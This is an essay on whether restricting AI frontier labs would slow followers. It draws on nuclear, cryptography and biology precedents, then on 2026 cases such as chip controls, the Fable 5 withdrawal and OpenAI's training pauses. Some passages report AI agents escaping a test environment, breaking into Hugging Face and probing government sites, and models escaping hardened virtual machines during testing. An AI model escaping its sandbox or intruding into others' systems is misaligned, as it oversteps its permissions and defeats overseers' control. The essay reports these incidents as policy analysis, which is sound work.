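The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to a common assumption. Textbooks and blueprints would survive, they say, but know-how lasts only while people practise it and train successors. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, anyone who wanted one would have to repeat something like the original invention.

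Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Some of the physicists thought building a bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, and many were working on engineering problems the physicists had overlooked.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer simulations could not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of design. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists add that copying the bomb took longer than inventing it. Soviet scientists needed slightly more time than the Americans, even with Fuchs's description and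 Stalin's full support. Britain also took longer, though several British scientists had worked on the original bomb.

The comparison with the Soviet Union is weaker evidence than it seems, because the country was in ruins and short of uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the devastation. They also concede that later programmes know roughly how hard the task is, can draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might find a simpler route to a crude bomb. Morland went further in a comment on Wellerstein's 2015 post, writing that it "was never very difficult" to know what to do with the nuclear material once a country had it. The Nth Country Experiment supports his claim as far as design is concerned, but it did not test whether newcomers could have built the bomb.

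The argument has nevertheless influenced thinking about disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of know-how as one reason disarmament would be hard to reverse.

A freeze of the frontier labs alone would not cause this kind of loss in AI, because followers would keep training models and probably hire some of the labs' staff. A worldwide halt might cause it, if it lasted long enough for experienced people to leave the field. The Los Alamos staffing plan is more relevant to a shorter freeze. Leading physicists underestimated the practical work in that plan by a factor of about 70, so followers with enough chips and published papers might also have much more left to do than they expect.

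### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message to them, and keeps a second, private key to decode it. The method now protects most communication on the internet.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, were the first to discover public-key cryptography. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but by then researchers in California and Massachusetts had long since made the same discoveries without knowing about it.

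| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| The RSA method of encryption | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack codes | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

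These cases are unusually good evidence about independent progress because the outsiders had no help from the people ahead of them. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to the method now called RSA. Whitfield Diffie had the same basic idea in 1975, and public researchers reached RSA about two years later. That would imply an independent rate of about two, with the outsiders moving twice as fast as GCHQ, but only because GCHQ had put few people on the problem. A frontier lab works much harder to exploit its discoveries.

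The last row shows how long a discovery can stay secret. A team at IBM found differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, while designing an encryption standard for the US government, and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Few people outside governments and IBM studied cryptography in 1974, but the public field had grown a great deal by the time Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique.

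The growth of public research on cryptography worried the NSA. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers, warning that publishing such work might break arms export laws. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later concluded that the agency had not told him to. Even so, Stanford's lawyers advised two of Martin Hellman's students not to present their papers at a conference that October, so Hellman presented them himself. At MIT, the inventors of RSA delayed sending out their paper for several months while the university took legal advice.

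In 1981, a panel of academics and officials proposed a compromise in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. This worked only as long as everyone cooperated. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

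Export controls lasted longer. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely sell encryption software abroad only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on a network of university computers. A 128-bit key, already common in the United States, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

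US export controls did little to keep strong encryption from people who wanted it. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years but never charged him. The controls did affect ordinary products, since many companies sold versions with weak encryption to foreign customers. American businesses complained that they were losing sales, and courts began to treat computer code as a form of speech. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

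### Biology

Biologists have more often restricted themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safety measures matched to the risk.

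The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and scientists appear to have respected it. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that leaders of the field had asked for the pause, and that everyone expected it to be short. Most of the laboratories also depended on public money, which gave governments a way to enforce the later rules. American officials issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

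In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals publishing the results to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause until January 2013 while governments worked out rules for supervising the research.

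The attempt to withhold the details ended sooner. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers, and both were published that spring and summer. Secrecy would have been difficult because so many people had already seen the results, and some argued that health officials needed the information to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The decision interrupted 21 projects, though officials later let ten of them continue. The pause applied only to federal money, so scientists with other funding could carry on. The government resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review system. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had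 written a stricter policy. The order also ended federal support for such work in China and other countries that the government considered a risk.

The campaign against mirror life began before anyone could create it. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause disastrous infections, and asked researchers not to create one. They thought this was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards mirror life but had given up that goal.

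There is no finished mirror organism to steal and no leader to copy, and few people have an immediate commercial reason to continue. Agreement is therefore easier than it would be in AI, where companies have already earned large sums. But because there is no leader, nobody can tell how much the campaign has slowed progress.

The difficulty of acquiring practical know-how may have limited biological weapons more than formal rules did. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined past weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. She found that money, equipment and written instructions often failed to produce the expected results. Success depended on stable teams whose members could learn from one another, and on managers who let them do so. Strict secrecy made this harder by keeping scientists apart.

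If she is right, a restriction can slow a group by breaking up its teams, even if every document survives. Secrecy may also slow the leader that imposes it. But her cases come mostly from the twentieth century, and laboratories can now buy many services and materials that earlier programmes had to develop themselves.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows how long each restriction held, which can differ greatly from how much it slowed research. Scientists may have had other work to do, or may have caught up quickly afterwards.

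| Restriction | Who held the knowledge | Physical bottleneck | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of fission papers, 1939 | Two groups, with others close behind | None for the experiments | Under a month | Joliot's refusal |
| American atomic monopoly | The US government and some British scientists | Uranium and the plants to process it | 4 years | A Soviet crash programme |
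| GCHQ's public-key methods | A few mathematicians | None | 2 to 6 years | Independent rediscovery |
| US encryption exports | Researchers and companies worldwide | None | Until 2000 | Business pressure and lawsuits |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A small number of laboratories | Slight | 7 months | Agreement on safety rules |
| H5N1 pause | About 40 researchers and their teams | High-security laboratories | 1 year | New government rules |
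| US virus funding pause | Laboratories with federal grants | High-security laboratories | 3 years | A new review system |

Voluntary agreements worked best when a few people held the knowledge and trusted one another to resume together. Joliot had no such trust in 1939. The biologists also agreed to stop only briefly, so their success is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept a halt with no fixed end.

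Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but AI chips are much harder to withhold than weapons material because they have many ordinary uses. The Soviet search for uranium also shows that a bottleneck can weaken once a government is willing to spend enough to get around it.

Wellerstein points out that for most technologies, written information is useless without practical skill and equipment. His exception is a computer virus, whose code is already the finished product. A trained AI model resembles the virus, so a leak of its weights would let a developer that is behind catch up at once. The leak would do much less to help that developer make further progress on its own, because training a better model is more like building a bomb, which takes skill and equipment.

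These famous cases are not a representative sample. Historians know about GCHQ's discoveries because the agency chose to reveal them, and other secrets may remain undiscovered. Research that scientists quietly decided not to start leaves even less of a trace. Both gaps in the record would make restrictions look less effective than they are. On the other hand, people celebrate Asilomar because the pause held, and may have forgotten other appeals that colleagues ignored.

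A fairer study would list every restriction, including the obscure ones, and track what happened to each. Gross came close to this with wartime patents, but the major cases here have no similar unrestricted cases to compare them with. There was only one Soviet bomb project, for example, so we can't tell whether Fuchs or the shortage of uranium mattered more.

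## Restrictions already placed on AI, and what followed

Governments and AI companies have restricted the publication of methods, the sale of chips, the release of models and, for a few weeks, training. Followers carried on each time, and their later progress gives some idea of how much they had relied on what they lost. The evidence is weak because nobody designed these restrictions as experiments and there is no unrestricted AI industry for comparison.

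### Withheld methods

The leading labs used to publish most of what they did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its sources of data and many of its training settings. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

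Meta took 23 months to copy GPT-3, whose details had been published, while DeepSeek took only about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whose details were secret. But secrecy may still have slowed followers down. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought a lot of money into the field, and many more developers could afford a large training run in 2024 than in 2021. Without the secrecy, catching up with GPT-4 might have taken only eight months.

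DeepMind's embargo is longer than the current lag between the best open-weight developers and the leading labs, so a developer who waited for DeepMind's papers would fall further behind than that. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag show no clear change since the embargo began. However, the embargo covered only one lab's papers, on a subject its rivals were already publishing little about. DeepSeek and Moonshot also published detailed reports, which replaced some of what the American labs no longer shared.

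It may also be too early to see the damage. In Gross's study of wartime patents, most of the missing follow-on inventions would have come three or four years after the original. If AI followed the same timetable, a paper withheld in 2025 would leave a gap in 2028 or 2029. AI research moves faster, but nobody has measured how much sooner its ideas lead to new ones.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. These controls are the longest-running large restriction on AI. They limit followers rather than leaders, so they are a poor test of how fast developers would progress without the leaders' work. Chinese developers lost compute but could still read American papers, use American models and see what the frontier labs had achieved.

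It is also unclear how much compute Chinese developers lost. After the first US export rules, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. One was the H800, which had slower connections between chips than the standard version. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China a year after the first rules. In 2025 it stopped sales of a weaker replacement, the H20, then allowed them again within months.

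Smuggling makes the loss even harder to estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That would be enough chips for several very large data centres at the high end of the range, but not enough for one at the low end.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against such arrangements. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other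 countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences. According to Tang, the rules took effect immediately, but a model that Chinese developers release this winter will mostly reflect computing power they used before then.

Chip controls seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot said that demand was pushing its chips to the limit, according to a headline cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot cannot use those chips for experiments while they are serving customers.

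Yet Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than expected from their compute. At the growth rates used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods should trail by about ten months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by about four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

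Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the difference to distillation, which he says partly evades the chip controls and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. He argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Another explanation is that scarce compute pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Both explanations may be true, and they cannot be distinguished by the size of the lag alone.

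The controls could have worked even though the lag is short. By the same arithmetic, if Chinese developers had the leaders' compute and all their present methods, they might have been six months ahead instead of four months behind. That estimate is surely too high, because copying and distillation cannot carry a developer past the frontier, and companies with plenty of chips have less reason to use them efficiently. But it gives a sense of how large an effect the controls could have had without it being visible in the test scores.

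### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

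The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same work. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

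Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order did not delay anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done, because a Chinese model could already do it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it for at least two weeks. Commey warned of this outcome, in which withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers.

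Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to keep the restriction in place while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The timing gives this some support, since the order ended just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on important hacking benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and promised officials earlier access to future models. Those concessions may have mattered more than Chinese competition.

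OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same month. It confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor thought such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

Neither restriction stopped the labs from training new models, although the order against Anthropic may have hindered its research by cutting off foreign staff. Followers mainly lost a few weeks' access to the newest models as teachers, but they could still use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models throughout.

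Anthropic's own restriction on public access to Mythos Preview lasted much longer. Opinions differ on what this gained in the five months before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. If the flaws had come to light in May, software companies would have had five months less to prepare.

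The government has since made early review of new models more routine, which will make the effects harder to study. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised a framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. Without that information, they cannot compare the models it delayed with those it did not affect.

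### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI is the only frontier lab known to have paused major training runs over safety in 2026, and it did so twice. The first pause came after the company disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported soon afterwards that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

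OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It does not give the dates, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the start in July. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued.

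The second pause came in September, after OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to stop within hours of disclosing those incidents on 25 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account from November 2026, gives an earlier start of 20 September and says the pause ended on 1 October, about 11 days later.

Open-weight developers released several strong models around these dates. The table includes the Fable withdrawal for comparison.

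| Restriction | Dates | Open-weight models released around then |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | 12 June to 1 July | GLM-5.2, probably in mid-June |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks from late July, with the largest run on hold for longer | Kimi K3 in July, Qwen3.8-Max in early August, Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | GLM-5.3 a few weeks before, Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks after |

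Moonshot and Alibaba must have done nearly all the work on the summer models in the middle row before OpenAI paused, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months. Moonshot had announced K3 on 15 July, before the pause began. The releases are therefore evidence of what followers were doing in the spring, not of how they responded to the pause.

Frontier AI progress continued at the other labs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI did not obviously fall behind, since its GPT-6 Astra tied for the top ECI score in October.

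Any effect would have been too small to measure. The frontier gained about 2.2 ECI points a month between April and November, so two weeks' progress is about one point. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, is 11 points wide.

If every frontier lab paused, followers would still have four months of work to copy, and their independent rate would not show until they had used it up. If that rate were one half, they would fall a little over four ECI points short of their old trend over the next four months. The difference might therefore just be visible eight months into the pause.

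Two weeks is also too short for many customers, researchers or rented chips to move from the paused lab to the labs behind it, or for investors to fund a new rival.

The safeguards that OpenAI added will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. Suppose a lab needed 20% more compute for everything it did, which is more than OpenAI describes. At the 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, this would cause a one-time delay of about 25 days. The engineering may have caused a longer delay, because OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

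OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes some of that work, including offline training environments and a large effort to find weaknesses in them using OpenAI's strongest models. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge, so frontier development may slow through many short pauses rather than one long one.

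### The dispute over banning open-weight models

The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Within days of its announcement, US officials were discussing how to limit the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* relays a report that they were considering procurement restrictions, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access the labs' technology.

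Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, replied that closed-model companies stood to gain from rules that made it harder for competitors to release anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing Chinese open models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

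Two days later a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but later signed. Anthropic did not sign. The companies argued that open models increase competition, help defenders and let many researchers look for faults. Many of these companies sell chips or cloud computing, so they earn money whichever model their customers run.

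Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he instead wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

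Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models and decided against it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. By November officials were considering a much weaker measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. This would include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

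A ban on American use of Chinese models would have been a poor way to slow AI. Chinese developers would have kept their chips, staff and customers outside the United States. The ban would have most affected American developers behind the frontier that build on Chinese models, such as Cursor. It might have reduced Moonshot's income and therefore its research, but everyone outside the United States, including attackers, could still have used the most advanced Chinese models.

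### What a rule can still reach

Both sides of the dispute accept that nobody can take back model weights once they are public. The companies that signed the letter also conceded that modified versions are hard to trace. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Future open-weight models depend on the few companies that can afford to build them. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 is larger. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If a handful of companies stopped publishing weights, the public would keep today's models but would have to improve them without new base models of that size.

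These companies have changed their minds before. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta, once the leading American supporter of open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed, which worried developers who had built on its earlier Llama models. On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and published a 6,500-word essay by Mark Zuckerberg in favour of open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). It also planned to release a version of Muse Spark (eWeek, 2026, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*).

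Alibaba went through a similar cycle. According to AI Central, from September 2025 it kept the weights of its largest models private and released open models only in what it called "developer-friendly sizes". Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* reported the reversal in August 2026. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week of unveiling it, though *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the open version handles only text. Both companies reopened while Washington was discussing restrictions, so the threat of a ban evidently did not deter them. Competition with Moonshot is a likelier reason for Alibaba's decision than anything the US government did.

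Alibaba's closed period is a small test of what happens when a major supplier of open weights withdraws. For almost a year its best models were unavailable for download, but the lag of the best open-weight models stayed at around four months because Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek were competing to replace Alibaba and kept releasing theirs. The effect of all these companies withdrawing together is unknown because it hasn't happened.

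## How proposals to slow AI deal with research outside the leading labs

Proposals to slow AI differ most in how far they reach beyond the frontier labs. "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that lab employees published in July 2026, would not yet bind anyone. Some people would slow only the American labs. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a worldwide pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project also published in July 2026, would slow development through a deal between the United States and China, while making nearly all AI research public. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes furthest and would ban much AI research everywhere.

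| Proposal | Whom it binds | Open-weight models | Research outside the frontier labs | Assumption about followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Nobody yet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | They would use a leader's pause to catch up |
| Slowing US labs alone | American frontier labs | No limit | No limit | They depend on American work |
| PauseAI | All countries | New ones above GPT-4's level need proof of safety | Possible limits on publishing training methods | Cheaper training will bring dangerous models within their reach |
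| Plan A | The US and China, then others | Frontier weights stay in guarded data centres | Open to all, but regulators slow new methods | Published methods are of limited use without many chips |
| MIRI treaty | All countries, if possible | Old ones can run, with limits on further training | Banned if it advances general-purpose AI | Some would eventually succeed with few chips |

### A petition for the means to slow down

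The petition asks the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", particularly as AI systems take over AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition does not ask any company to slow down now.

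The petition says that competition deters every company and country from slowing down alone, which implies that followers would take advantage of a leader's pause. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 1,095 signatures from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so most signatories work for companies that a rule would probably apply to first.

How a rule affected developers behind the leading labs would depend on how it defined "the frontier". If it restricted only named companies, other developers could overtake them by advancing on their own faster than the rule allowed those companies to advance. A rule that set a level of capability would apply the same limit to other developers in participating countries once they reached that level.

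Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Slowing the American labs first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because much of China's progress builds on American work. *America First* makes the same argument but admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

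Another proposal in the interview is to limit how labs use their compute, for example to 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. A lab that now splits its compute equally between the two would lose three fifths of its research compute. At the 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, this would cause a one-time delay of about four months. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed the discovery of better methods.

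Slowing only American labs works best if the independent rate is low, but a mild slowdown can still work if the rate is fairly high. If American labs slowed to 70% of their old speed and the independent rate were 0.5, followers would never overtake them, and a level of AI that had been twelve months away would arrive about five months late. With a rate of 0.8 and a four-month lag, followers would take the lead after about 13 months, but the same level would still arrive almost five months late. In this example, China overtaking American labs would affect who leads much more than how fast AI advances.

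Scher and colleagues reject a pause by the United States alone because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That figure describes how far behind the company is, not how fast it would progress on its own. They also say it is unclear how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### How a compute limit wears away

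PauseAI would limit the compute in a training run to 10^25 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would limit it to 10^24. Regulators can estimate a run's compute before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier proposal to limit compute. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), treaty proposals generally set lower limits than existing legislation does.

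Better methods weaken any fixed limit, because developers can do more with the same compute. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then the limit that holds capability constant after t years is

starting limit / g^t.

If efficiency doubles each year, the limit must fall eightfold in three years. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit needed after 3 years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
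|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 18 years |
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Their treaty would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored and would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Those chips could complete a run near the 10^22 limit in about a week. If efficiency improves at the assumed rate, within about four years they could train a model as capable as one that would take a prohibited amount of compute today.

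The erosion may be slower than that, because some of the most valuable methods help less at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates work out to gains of just over twofold a year for a budget of about 10^22 FLOP and 1.3-fold a year for tiny budgets.

PauseAI's proposed limit on training compute would already miss some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, yet Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less than half the compute the limit allows. The proposal would also cover any model that its developer expects to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

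A limit on compute might also slow the search for better methods. In the model used by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress. They conclude that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a compute slowdown would hold back progress from both compute and better algorithms.

Their model rules out AI improving its own software ever faster without more compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this could happen, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months. If that happened, officials would have to lower the limit very quickly.

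PauseAI expects that training a superintelligent model may eventually cost only a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggests considering limits on better hardware and on publishing algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient. A publication limit would most affect universities and followers such as DeepSeek, because frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret. It would probably slow followers' independent progress by making it harder for them to build on one another's work, but each developer could still use its own discoveries.

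### Banning the research itself

Scher and colleagues argue that if a treaty limits only compute, AI will keep improving through better algorithms. They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

One proposed treaty would restrict research on training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered machines, and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international technical body would decide which research is prohibited, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

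A compute limit alone would not have stopped the experiments behind the transformer and several other widely used methods on Barnett's list, because those experiments were too small to need approval under the treaty's training rules. Only a ban on the research would have stopped them.

Under the treaty, people could keep running existing open-weight models, but further training would need approval above 10^22 FLOP and would be illegal above 10^23. Large volunteer projects would probably have to end. The treaty treats machines that train a model together over a network as one cluster, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

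Governments would also have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, while millions know the basics. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work, and governments could grant whistleblowers asylum. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk about an earlier draft, Scher acknowledged that checking compliance with the research ban looked hard and was a weak point. A few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

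### Publishing the research instead

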